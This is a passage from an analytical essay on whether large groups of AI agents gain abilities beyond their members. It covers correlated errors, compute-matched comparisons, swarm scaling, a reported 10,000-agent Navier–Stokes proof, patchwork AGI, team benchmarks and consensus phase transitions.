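By the tests in the previous section, the result of independent attempts is close to a plain sum. If n agents each answer correctly with probability p, the expected number of correct answers is n times p, and swapping the agents doesn't change it. The chance that at least one agent succeeds isn't additive, since a second agent adds nothing when the first has already succeeded. The group's success can even show synergy, as the number of heads in two coin tosses does, although the agents never communicate.

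### Votes and shared mistakes

Many questions have answers that can't be checked in advance. A company that asks 101 agents whether a merger will pay off therefore has to combine their answers, for example by taking a vote. If each agent is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions like this and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong just as often.

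Copies of one model learned from the same data, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. The correlation ρ measures how far errors go together, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. If n agents make equally reliable estimates of some number and every pair has correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With ρ = 0.3, a thousand copies count as about 3.3 independent ones. Averaging cancels only the errors that differ from copy to copy, and the shared part remains however many copies there are. The effective number can therefore never exceed 1/ρ.

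| Correlation | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

Ten copies with a correlation of 0.1 are worth more than a thousand with a correlation of 0.3. In a large group, making the copies more different from one another would often help more than adding copies.

The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide for majority votes. Suppose each agent is right 60% of the time, and all of them follow the same line of thought on three questions in ten and err independently on the rest. Their correlation is 0.3, so the effective number of a thousand agents is about three. A majority of three independent voters would be right about 65% of the time, but a majority of the thousand agents is right about 88% of the time. Adding more copies can't raise that figure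 further.

A checker lets the group adopt an answer that hardly any member gave. Suppose 2% of the copies find the right answer, 30% make the same tempting mistake, and the rest give various other answers. The mistake wins a vote, and its win becomes more certain as more copies vote. With a checker, 100 copies find the right answer 87% of the time, however common the mistake is. This is one reason to expect large groups of copies to do especially well in mathematics, where software can verify a formal proof, and in programming, where tests catch many faults.

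The checker has to become more reliable as the problems get harder, though. Suppose it wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect answers. If 2% of attempts are correct, about a third of the answers it passes are wrong. If only one attempt in ten thousand is correct, 99% of them are wrong.

### One agent with the same budget

A team of ten agents usually uses more computing power than one agent, so if the team does better, the extra computing power may be the only reason. A fair comparison gives the single agent as much computing power as the whole team uses.

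In theory, one agent with enough memory could run all of a team's steps in series. It would play the first member for a while, write down the result and any messages, and then play the second member using only what that member would have known. It would reach the same answer as the team, only later. So a team of copies can't work out anything that one copy couldn't, if there is enough time. The team does have an advantage when the work must happen simultaneously, such as guarding ten entrances.

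Current models don't have enough memory for one agent to process as much text as several can together. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, the multi-agent version of Claude Research uses 3.75 times as many tokens (short pieces of text, on average somewhat less than a word) as a single agent. To use that many tokens in a single context, the text a model can take into account at one time, an agent would need to handle long texts better than current language models can. Even when everything fits, Epoch AI adds, near-duplicate stretches of code can confuse a model.

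A single agent could avoid much of this by keeping its notes in separate files and opening only the ones it needs. It would then be organised like the team, whose advantage came from keeping memories separate. Using ten agents is just one way to do that. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which compares 180 set-ups on matched budgets, likewise reports that extra agents help only on tasks that split into parts.

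### What parallel work buys

Running agents in parallel saves time but uses more computing power. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much more in *Swarm Scaling*, a September 2026 essay that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarises in *Import AI 475* (2026). Ord treats a swarm of agents as another way to apply more computing power to a question. A swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each agent in the swarm therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, and since the four worked in parallel, they could in theory finish in half the time.

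Returns diminish as the swarm grows. Using ten times as many agents achieves as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. Ord writes this gain as 10^λ, where λ would be 1 if the agents never wasted each other's effort. A gain of three to five times corresponds to a λ of about 0.5 to 0.7. Economists use a similar number for research teams, called the "stepping on toes" parameter because larger teams duplicate more work. If the same λ holds for a hundredfold increase in agents, the gain is equivalent to only 9 to 25 times the tokens.

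Ord had hoped for a lower λ, because that would have made an intelligence explosion less likely. Clark thinks the returns could still rise as engineers learn to coordinate agents, and cites a hacking incident at the AI platform Hugging Face as a case where agents achieved more together than their separate efforts would have added up to. If Clark is right, λ reflects how well today's agents are organised as much as it reflects the effect of adding more of them.

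The speedup from adding agents is also limited because some steps must wait for others. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates tasks as networks of steps, where each step can start only after the steps it depends on are finished. A typical task has about 723 steps in 17 layers, and a step in the deepest layer takes ten times as long as one in the first layer. By these figures, one agent would need roughly 3,000 units of time for the whole task, while the longest chain of dependent steps takes about 94. Even an unlimited number of agents could therefore work only about 30 times as fast as one.

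Chai fitted the shape of these networks to two real searches for better ways to train AI models, one for language and one for images. In both, the best recipe appeared more than 90% of the way down the network. More agents can try more variants at each level, but they can't test an improvement to a recipe before that recipe has been found.

Instead of running more agents in parallel, a company can also save time by making a single model answer faster. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* calculates the trade-off between speed and cost for models spread over several chips. For tasks in which each step depends on the one before, speeding up the agent is the only use of extra computing that helps much.

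### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing system across many very general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. It might understand things that people cannot, as people understand things that other animals cannot.

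Bostrom expected collective superintelligence to do best on problems that split into parts its members can solve in parallel and verify separately. He doubted that more members could always make up for lower quality, and asked whether an office building full of hack writers could produce a novel as good as Proust's. He also argued that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the other two.

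Speed is the more flexible of the first two. An agent that runs a thousand times faster can imitate a thousand ordinary agents by playing them in turn, but they cannot imitate it when each step depends on the last. Greater speed also does not require greater intelligence. *LLMs can be faster* observes that no law of nature limits a human-level AI to the speed of human thought.

Genewein and colleagues argue that scaling alone could produce ASI by increasing both the number and the speed of AI systems. They imagine millions or billions of human-level AGI systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than before. They find it hard to deny that this would be a step change from AGI to ASI, even if no single system were more capable than a person.

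Genewein and colleagues expect an ASI to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and to do so perhaps ten times faster. Ten thousand experts working for ten years put in 100,000 years of work. If the problem split up perfectly, 100,000 agents of expert ability could do that work in one year at human speed, or 1,000 agents could do it in the same time at a hundred times human speed. Such numbers are plausible. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, grows about tenfold a year. Another decade at that rate would increase it ten-billionfold, enough to run more copies of each AI instance running today than there are people on Earth.

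The comparison is weakest on how the work would be divided among the agents. Its human experts are well coordinated, while a billion agents that ignored one another would be more like a population than a research institute. Genewein and colleagues treat the organisation of such a collective as a separate question. They leave open whether agents built on the same model can produce synergy, and write that today's AI collectives often gain from parallel work rather than specialisation.

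Another difficulty is that their AGI matches the median person, and most people have no chance of proving a hard theorem, however many of them try. They would presumably answer that AI is already superhuman at many tasks, so the first AGI would match the median person only in its weakest areas. But then some of the leap to ASI comes from the ability of each member.

If all the work could be divided among copies, adding more would only increase the amount of work done, but the results could still be different in kind. In the 1910s the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson tried to calculate a six-hour weather forecast by hand, which took him about six weeks. He later imagined a hall of 64,000 people calculating together to keep up with the weather. They would do the same sums as Richardson, but finish early enough for the forecast to be useful. Enough copies of an AI system with ordinary intelligence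 could likewise have extraordinary effects by finishing work while it still mattered.

More copies alone could therefore disrupt an economy, and might break the trend of AI progress, even if the first two premises of the group claim were false. The increase could also be abrupt, because the computers that train an AGI could start running many copies of it as soon as training ended. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in ten years. At that rate, a run that costs several million dollars now would cost several dollars in ten years.

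### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem is the best-known case of a large collective doing something that no person or AI had managed. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, forming a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, even when the motion starts smoothly. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the agents showed they can by constructing a vortex that spirals inwards under a smooth outside force until its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

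OpenAI started the run on 1 September 2026 with an unreleased model that it had been training for only a few days. It divided the agents into groups whose members could message each other, run programs and read a stored copy of the internet. It asked some groups to prove that the flow stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. OpenAI also set an easier problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours.

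The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to work from. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, collect each group's most useful insights for the others. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it. A group of about 10,000 agents that had received this guidance reached the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

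Executives put the cost of the work on Navier–Stokes in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The work took about 130 billion tokens of output and 2.7 million messages. If 10,000 agents had shared it equally, each would have written 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages, about three an hour. Each would have written some 48,000 tokens between messages, the length of a short book. The agents evidently spent most of their effort working alone, though even a rare message can matter if it contains the right lemma.

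At the same pace, one agent would need about 100 years to write 130 billion tokens, but it might need far fewer to match the group. If Ord's range held for 10,000 agents, which is a long way to extrapolate, the group achieved as much as one agent would with 81 to 625 times as many tokens as each member had. One agent could then have matched the group in ten months to six years. On this reading, adding the other 9,999 agents saved time but used far more tokens than one agent would have needed.

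These figures can't show whether interaction was necessary. If each agent had one chance in 10,000 of finding the proof alone, at least one of 10,000 agents working separately would have found it 63% of the time. Nobody knows the true chance, and it could have been far lower, in which case the messages may have been essential.

A simple model shows how much they could have mattered. In it, a proof has 20 steps, and an agent has an even chance of getting each step right. One agent gets all 20 right about once in a million tries, and 10,000 separate attempts have only about a 1% chance of producing a complete proof. Suppose instead that the agents can check each step and share the ones that hold up. Ten agents per step are then enough for about a 98% chance of a complete proof. The gain comes from saving partial results, so a single agent with a notebook would get it too, finishing after an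 average of about 40 tries at individual steps. OpenAI's groups had channels for this kind of sharing in their own messages and in the summaries from Codex.

The run also changed too many things at once for a before-and-after comparison to help. Between the Euler result and the Navier–Stokes result, the number of agents rose about a hundredfold, the model improved, and the agents gained a solved example. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, who chose what the groups would share and when. OpenAI can't rule out that its models improved partly through data from two mathematicians who used its products while working on related problems, though it considers this unlikely. OpenAI also reports no run with the same number of agents and the same budget but no messages.

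The Euler problem would be the practical one to use for that comparison. By Ord's range, one agent could match the work of those 100 agents in roughly three to seven weeks. Researchers could give the same number of tokens to one agent with good notes, to 100 agents that never communicate, and to 100 agents that do. They would need a model that had never seen the published solution, and would have to repeat the runs several times, since a single success could be luck. If the 100 agents that never communicated solved the problem as often as the 100 that did, the number of agents would be enough to explain the result.

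## Dividing work among different agents

A hospital employs surgeons, anaesthetists and pharmacists because hardly anyone could master all three jobs, and together they can carry out operations that none of them could manage alone. A group of AI agents might gain abilities in the same way if its members differ in skills, tools or knowledge. Researchers can test this by comparing a team's performance with that of its best member working alone.

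### Patchwork AGI

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) give the example of a group of agents producing a financial report. Agent A coordinates the work, and first asks agent B to search the web for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D runs code to analyse trends in those figures. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. No agent could have produced the report alone, so the researchers count financial analysis as a capability of the group.

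By Wimsatt's conditions they are right, because if B and D swapped jobs, the work would stop. But these agents lack abilities only because of how someone assigned the tools. If agent A could search, read documents and run code, as many current agents can, it could write the whole report. The example would be more convincing if no single agent could have all these abilities.

The patchwork AGI hypothesis extends the example to intelligence in general. It holds that general capability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is an AGI. The hypothesis builds on the unevenness of AI skills. The same model may reason at doctoral level on a hard problem but make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. If different agents have different gaps, a network that sends each task to the right agent could cover all of them. Developers increase these differences when they build scaffolding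 for one field, since that often makes an agent worse at other things. The agents also need ways to find one another and exchange work, so Tomašev and colleagues emphasize common technical standards for connecting agents and tools.

They argue that the most advanced models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Even if the top models became much cheaper, specialised models might still cost slightly less. Demand would therefore support many kinds of agents, along with software to route work among them. On this view, AGI would be a "state of affairs" in the economy rather than a particular machine.

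This is a good argument for expecting many kinds of agents, but a weaker one for expecting them to do more together than the best model can do alone. A company may give its invoices to a cheap model even though an expensive one would process them just as well. That saves money without adding to what the network can do. For AGI to come from a patchwork, some of the other agents must be able to do tasks that the best general model can't.

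Patchwork AGI could arrive gradually, as agents with new skills join the network, or suddenly, when someone introduces a better orchestrator, the program that splits up tasks and assigns them. An orchestrator adds no new skill, but it can make hand-offs between agents more reliable, which matters because errors compound over a long project. If a project needs ten hand-offs and each works 80% of the time, the project succeeds only 11% of the time. An orchestrator that made each hand-off work 98% of the time would raise the success rate to 82%, and it could do so in every field the network covers.

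Tomašev and colleagues also describe a version without any orchestrator, in which agents find one another and buy the skills they lack. The agents might also hire people for narrow tasks. The researchers would still call this patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, as long as the agents set the goals and coordinated the work. How soon any of this happens depends partly on the cost of connecting agents. If that cost fell almost to zero, the network could grow dense very quickly.

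The engineer Eric Drexler proposed something similar in 2019, called Comprehensive AI Services. As Tomašev and colleagues describe it, Drexler argued that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from the coordination of many AI services, each with a limited task, than from one all-purpose agent. The patchwork hypothesis adds the safety concern that general intelligence might emerge from such a network without anyone planning it or, at first, noticing it.

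### Which tasks gain from a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* provides the most useful controlled evidence on when teams succeed. Its current version covers 260 configurations, up from the 180 mentioned in the last section, and Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) have published the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. In each configuration, one model worked on one benchmark in one of five arrangements:

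- A single agent does everything.
- Independent agents work separately, and a program joins their answers without comparing them.
- A centralised team has an orchestrator that assigns the work and checks the results.
- The agents in a decentralised team debate with one another to reach a consensus.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its other agents can also exchange messages.

The researchers kept the prompts, tools and computing limits the same throughout. The table gives the single agent's average success rate on each benchmark and the relative change when independent agents or a centralised team did the work instead.

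| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent agents | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| PlanCraft (crafting objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

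Decentralised teams did best on web research (+9%) and office tasks (+6%). On software repair and crafting, every kind of team did worse than one agent. Across all benchmarks and team types, the average change was −0.3%.

The researchers looked at records of individual runs to explain the contrast between finance and crafting. A single agent researching a merger had to go through the sources one by one and did not get far with any of them. A centralised team could send one agent to the regulatory news, another to the company's filings and a third to the effects on its operations. A single agent needed only three steps to craft a wall in Minecraft: it looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and made the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting. Looking up the recipe takes no time and every agent can see the inventory, so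 the first two agents only used up the budget.

The finance benchmark closely resembles the financial report example, but the gain did not come from complementary skills, because all the agents in a team used the same model and tools. Most of the gain did not depend on communication either. The centralised team raised the success rate by 28 percentage points, from 35% to 63%, and independent agents that never exchanged a message achieved about 20 of those points. Only the remaining 8 points can be due to the orchestrator.

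The losses may partly reflect small token budgets. A trial used 4,800 tokens on average, so three agents sharing that amount would have 1,600 each. The agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run averaged 13 million each. Dividing a simple task matters less when every agent has plenty of tokens left. It is also unclear how closely the budgets matched in practice. Hybrid teams succeeded almost as often as single agents but had only a fifth as many successes per token, which suggests they used more tokens. If so, the comparison favoured the teams, and some of the gain in finance may have come from the extra computation.

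Large teams also spend more of their effort on coordination. A team of ten would take about 157 turns on a task that one agent finishes in about seven, according to the researchers' fitted curve. A collective of thousands could therefore work only if most of its members rarely exchanged messages, as in the Navier–Stokes run.

### How mistakes spread

Agents can pass on their mistakes as well as their results. The researchers used the records of each run to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, with a single agent counting as 1. The factor was 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. Independent agents failed on 63% of tasks on average and a single agent on 53%, so they failed about 1.2 times as often, not 17 times.

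Centralised teams did better than independent agents because their orchestrator could compare the members' results before combining them. In 16% to 25% of cases, single agents left out facts they had already established. The rate was 8% in centralised teams but 24% among independent agents, which had no orchestrator to catch the omissions. More communication did not always help. Failures such as misunderstood messages and conflicts over tasks occurred at a rate of 12% in hybrid teams, compared with 2% in centralised ones.

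### Whether better agents still need a team

The title of the published study refers to its main finding, that a team helps less when a single agent already does well. In the researchers' statistical model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236z

where z is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero when z is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that level, additional agents tend to do harm. On the two benchmarks that the researchers added later, the 45% rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

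The exact threshold is much less certain than this suggests. The plausible range for the first number in the formula runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone would put the threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to almost 0.7 above it. The second number, which represents the shrinking benefit, is not statistically reliable once the researchers account for similarities between results from the same benchmark. After that adjustment, teams still tend to do better on tasks where a single agent also does better, but that is a different claim. Kim and colleagues sensibly call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal scaling principle.

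The benefit of using a team has to shrink somewhat as single agents improve, because a 90% success rate can rise by at most about 11%, to 100%. But the threshold applies to a model's performance on a particular task, and people give better models harder tasks. Even if teams stop helping with today's financial analysis, they may still help with problems that no single agent can reliably solve, and those problems matter more for any singularity.

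The study also provides some evidence about the sudden route to patchwork AGI. The researchers tested centralised teams on web research, combining strong and weak models from the same family. In all three families, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one. Replacing only the orchestrator may therefore achieve less than the hypothesis suggests, although developers had not trained any of these models specifically to orchestrate.

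### Teams that ignore their experts

Agents in a network need to recognise which of them is right as well as assign the work. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El et al., 2026) tested whether they can do this without an orchestrator. Four agents discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. In two of the tasks, which psychologists have long used to study human teams, the agents ranked 15 items by their value for survival after a crash on the Moon or a fire at sea. One agent received all the expert information.

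The teams' rankings were much worse than the expert's own. On the Moon task, their error was 79% larger than the expert's when they did not know who the expert was, and 82% larger when they did. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is, but the agents tended to compromise instead. In one discussion, the expert explained that a portable heater was of little use because the spacesuits already regulated temperature, and another agent proposed moving the heater up the list as a compromise. Teams that compromised more often did worse on the Moon task.

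The problem got worse as teams grew from two agents to four and then eight. However, the same habit protected teams from sabotage, because they gave little weight to an agent instructed to mislead them. The researchers suspect that developers have trained models to be too agreeable, but they did not test this. They also used small, old models for these tasks, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, so current agents may behave differently.

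In a second experiment, the researchers tested stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. Each team combined different models, and sometimes a weaker model correctly answered a question that a stronger one got wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column is roughly what a team would score if it always chose the right answer when at least one member had it.

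| Benchmark | Best member | Team | Team that knew the expert | At least one member correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

The study's headline result is that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their experts. This compares the ordinary team with the table's last column, a score that no actual member achieved. The paper's conclusion gives the same range for teams that knew who the expert was, but the table shows that those teams fell only about 4% to 24% short. These teams also beat the best member on four of the five benchmarks, but they had an unfair advantage because the researchers had used the correct answers to choose the expert for each question.

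Without that help, no team beat its best member. Most of the differences are too small to mean much with 100 questions, but four agents talking for four rounds use far more computation than one agent answering once, so a user would have done better to use the best model alone.

The last column is more encouraging for the patchwork hypothesis. For almost half the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many fields, at least one member had the right answer, although the best member got only 29% right. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky, since four agents have four chances to guess. Still, the other members seem to have known things the best one didn't, and the team failed to use most of that knowledge.

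Other experiments have found similar difficulties. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work. Better models alone may not solve this. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models that were instructed to help their teammates and lost nothing by doing so, and found that a model's general capability did not predict how well it cooperated.

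### A research team of nine agents

One of this year's strongest results in favour of teams comes from scientific research. In *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) built a team of nine agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three analysts propose experiments, and the other six agents carry them out. They share a record of every result, a list of failed ideas, the best program so far and a forum where they criticise one another's proposals. No orchestrator directs the agents, which form smaller teams around promising ideas and regroup when progress stops.

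In one test, the agents had to improve a program that trains a small language model, and each experiment was a five-minute training run. The researchers gave the team and a single agent the same starting program, which the team had already improved, and the same list of failed ideas. The team found seven improvements in 93 experiments, although one was only a correction to the starting score to allow for noise. The single agent found none in 100. It kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values and never tried the team's first successful idea, which was to change the order of two steps inside the model.

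A test on proteins is more reliable because the researchers repeated it. The team of agents started from an existing method for predicting how mutations affect a protein's binding. Over three runs, its predictions reached an average correlation of 0.838 with measured values, compared with 0.809 for three runs of a single agent given the same number of experiments. Results varied little enough between runs that luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

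These comparisons matched the number of experiments but not the number of tokens. The team used more tokens, though within the same order of magnitude, because its agents spent more of them discussing what to try. This is a sensible comparison for a laboratory whose experiments cost far more than its tokens, and the team is the better choice there. The comparison does not meet the equal-compute test from the last section, because a single agent with as many tokens might also have chosen better experiments.

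The finance result of Kim and colleagues is therefore the closest to a win at equal compute, despite the doubts about how many tokens the teams used. Much of that benefit came from parallel work. Gao and colleagues provide better evidence that communication matters, because they also ran nine agents that kept private notes and could not see one another's results. On a task about signals between cells, these isolated agents scored 0.435, compared with 0.924 for the full team. On the language-model task, they achieved only about 70% of the team's improvement. The difference was small on a third task, predicting whether a drug blocks a channel in the heart, where they scored 0.853 and the full team scored 0.867.

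### Whether copies can specialise

All nine agents in that team were copies of the same model, so it is a useful case for considering whether copies can gain anything from specialisation, a question Genewein and colleagues leave open. People specialise largely because learning takes time. A surgeon who also trained as a lawyer would have less practice at surgery. Copies of a model already have all the skills that training gave them, so telling one it is a lawyer and another it is an accountant teaches neither anything.

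People also specialise to free up time. Genewein and colleagues note that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to farm, hunt or gather his food. AI agents could get this benefit without differing in ability, since one copy could do the farming while another did the physics. They would look like specialists, but either could do the other's job. Genewein and colleagues therefore call specialisation in today's collectives "often superficial".

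Research on creativity supports their view. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, asked teams of agents for ideas on problems such as plastic waste, and human judges rated the ideas without knowing their source. Giving each agent in a GPT-4.1 team a different persona made no difference to the average creativity score (0.267 with personas, 0.269 without). Teams of six did no better than teams of three.

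The best team arrangement beat a single agent for each of the three models that the researchers tested both ways. But they compared the best of several arrangements with one single-agent baseline, which favours the teams. How the agents organised their discussion mattered less when the model reasoned for longer before answering. The gap between the best and worst kinds of discussion was 0.096 points for GPT-4.1, but only 0.023 for OpenAI's o3 at a high reasoning setting. Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may already do some of this deliberation internally, which fits the argument-like reasoning that Evans and colleagues found inside single models.

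Agents can also choose roles for themselves. *Drop The Hierarchy And Roles* (2026) describes 25,000 tasks given to groups of 4 to 256 agents. Given little more than a fixed speaking order, the agents invented specialised roles and stayed out of tasks that did not suit them. This shows that groups can organise themselves without a designer, though the agent with the title of statistician may not have known more statistics than the others.

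The nine-agent research team provides better evidence that roles can help. When Gao and colleagues removed the three analysts and gave their duties to the other agents, the score on the heart-channel task fell from 0.867 to 0.738. But nine agents working in complete isolation scored 0.853 on it, so the drop may reflect poor organisation more than the value of specialists. On the task about signals between cells, by contrast, removing the analysts lowered the score much less than isolating the agents did.

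Copies of the same model can become different through memory. An agent that has spent a week on a company's accounts will have notes that a fresh copy lacks, and may work faster and make fewer mistakes. But unlike a person's experience, those notes are easy to copy, so any other agent on the same model could load them and take over the job. The only advantage left to specialists would be having separate memories, and that advantage will shrink as models learn to handle more text.

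Additional training can specialise agents more deeply, after which they are no longer identical. A developer might train one version on chemistry and another on contract law. But the same developer could use both sets of data to train the next general model. Many of a patchwork's skills may therefore end up in a single system, and the network would be ahead only until that model came out.

### What division of labour adds

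The evidence is mixed for the second premise, that a collective offers something new rather than just more of what its members could already do. Teams improved greatly at financial analysis, but mostly because several similar agents searched in parallel. The research team benefited from sharing results, but a single agent with more tokens and better notes might have made the same discoveries. In other cases, dividing the work often made no difference or made results worse.

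None of these experiments included a task that a team could do but a single agent with the same tools, information and computing could not. They were not designed to look for one, since most used standard benchmarks that a single agent can at least attempt. The negative results are also limited, because most of the teams had fewer than ten members, had little or no training in working together, and ran on models that are now well behind the best.

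The second premise is most plausible where nobody can put all the information into one system. Suppose several hospitals have evidence about a rare side effect of a drug, but privacy law prevents them from pooling their patient records. An agent at each hospital could study the local records and share only the totals, and together the agents might detect a danger that can't be detected at any one hospital. A more intelligent agent at one hospital could not detect it, however many tokens it had.

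Tomašev and colleagues compare networks of agents to markets, where prices combine knowledge dispersed among many buyers and sellers. Such a network would have an ability that none of its members has, and a better model would not make the network unnecessary. This would not be a new kind of ability, because human markets and research networks already have it, but agents might combine dispersed knowledge much faster and on a larger scale, which could matter a great deal.

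## How large groups of agents come to agree, sometimes suddenly

It doesn't matter whether a country drives on the left or the right, as long as everyone drives on the same side. Large groups of AI agents can settle choices like this without a leader, a vote or an instruction to agree. Under some conditions, a small change in the members takes the whole group from disorder to agreement, or flips it from one opinion to the opposite. This is the clearest case of a sharp group-level change, which the group claim requires for new properties to break the trend of AI progress.

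### Choosing between two meaningless options

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, had groups of agents choose between two meaningless options, the letters k and z. Half of the agents started with each letter. At every step, a program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the others with their current choices, and asked which option it supported. The prompt never told the agent to agree with anyone. The program also swapped the two letters at random to cancel out any bias a model had toward one of them.

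These are agents only in a thin sense, since they have no tools and no memory of earlier rounds. But the simplicity let the researchers describe each model by a single number. Let m be the average opinion, which is +1 if everyone supports the first option, −1 if everyone supports the second, and 0 if the group is evenly split. The probability that an agent picks the first option is then close to

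P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here tanh is a function that rises from −1 to +1 in an S-shaped curve, and β measures how strongly the majority influences an agent. An agent with β = 0 chooses between the two options at random, and one with a very large β always joins the majority. The formula fitted all ten models except GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Suppose 30 of 50 agents support the first option, so m is 0.2. If β is 0.5, the next agent picks that option 55% of the time. This is less than the 60% who already support it, so the lead tends to shrink. If β is 2, the next agent picks it 69% of the time, so the lead tends to grow. As the lead grows, agents become even more likely to pick that option, until only a few dissent.

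### Where agreement begins

The group settles where agents choose the first option exactly as often as the group already supports it. In terms of the average opinion, this means

m* = tanh(βm*)

An even split (m* = 0) always satisfies this equation. If β is 1 or less, it is the only solution and no lead lasts. If β is above 1, there are two more solutions, one favoring each option, and the even split becomes unstable, so a small lead grows. The table's figures come from this equation, and those for dissenters are averages.

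| β | m* | Share in the majority | Dissenters among 50 | Dissenters among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | no lasting majority | – | – |
| 1.2 | 0.66 | 83% | 8.5 | 171 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 98% | 1.1 | 21 |
| 3.5 | 0.998 | 99.9% | 0.05 | 0.9 |

The change at β = 1 is a phase transition, a change in the state of a whole system when a control quantity passes a critical value. Physicists use the same equation for a simple model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of the others and heat disturbs that alignment. A high β corresponds to a low temperature. Iron loses its magnetism in much the same way when it is heated past a critical temperature.

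At this transition, m* rises steeply but without a jump. Just above the critical value of β, m* is approximately √(3(β − 1)), which starts from zero. Raising β from 1 to 1.01 brings m* to about 0.17, a split of roughly 58 to 42, and m* passes through every value in between. Physicists call such a transition continuous, unlike the boiling of water, where the density drops all at once.

Only an infinitely large group has an exact critical point. In a finite group, chance creates temporary majorities even when β is below 1. With β = 0.9, a group of 50 can easily drift to a split of 33 to 17 and back, while a group of 5,000 would usually stay within a few percentage points of an even split. Someone who saw only a few snapshots of the smaller group would struggle to tell whether β was slightly below or slightly above 1.

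Full agreement takes a stronger pull. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has on average about N × e^(−2β) dissenters. That number falls to one when β reaches (ln N)/2, where ln is the natural logarithm. This threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Below it, the time needed to reach unanimity grows exponentially with group size, and in practice a large group never gets there. Above it, squaring the number of agents only doubles the time needed.

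For 1,000 agents, raising β from 2 to 3.5 increases the chance that all of them agree at a given moment from around one in a billion to around 40%. The increase would seem sudden to anyone who needed unanimity, even though the equation has no jump in it. The most favourable reading for the group claim is that developers improve their models steadily, and at some point large groups of these models begin to do something they practically never did before.

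### How large a group can grow

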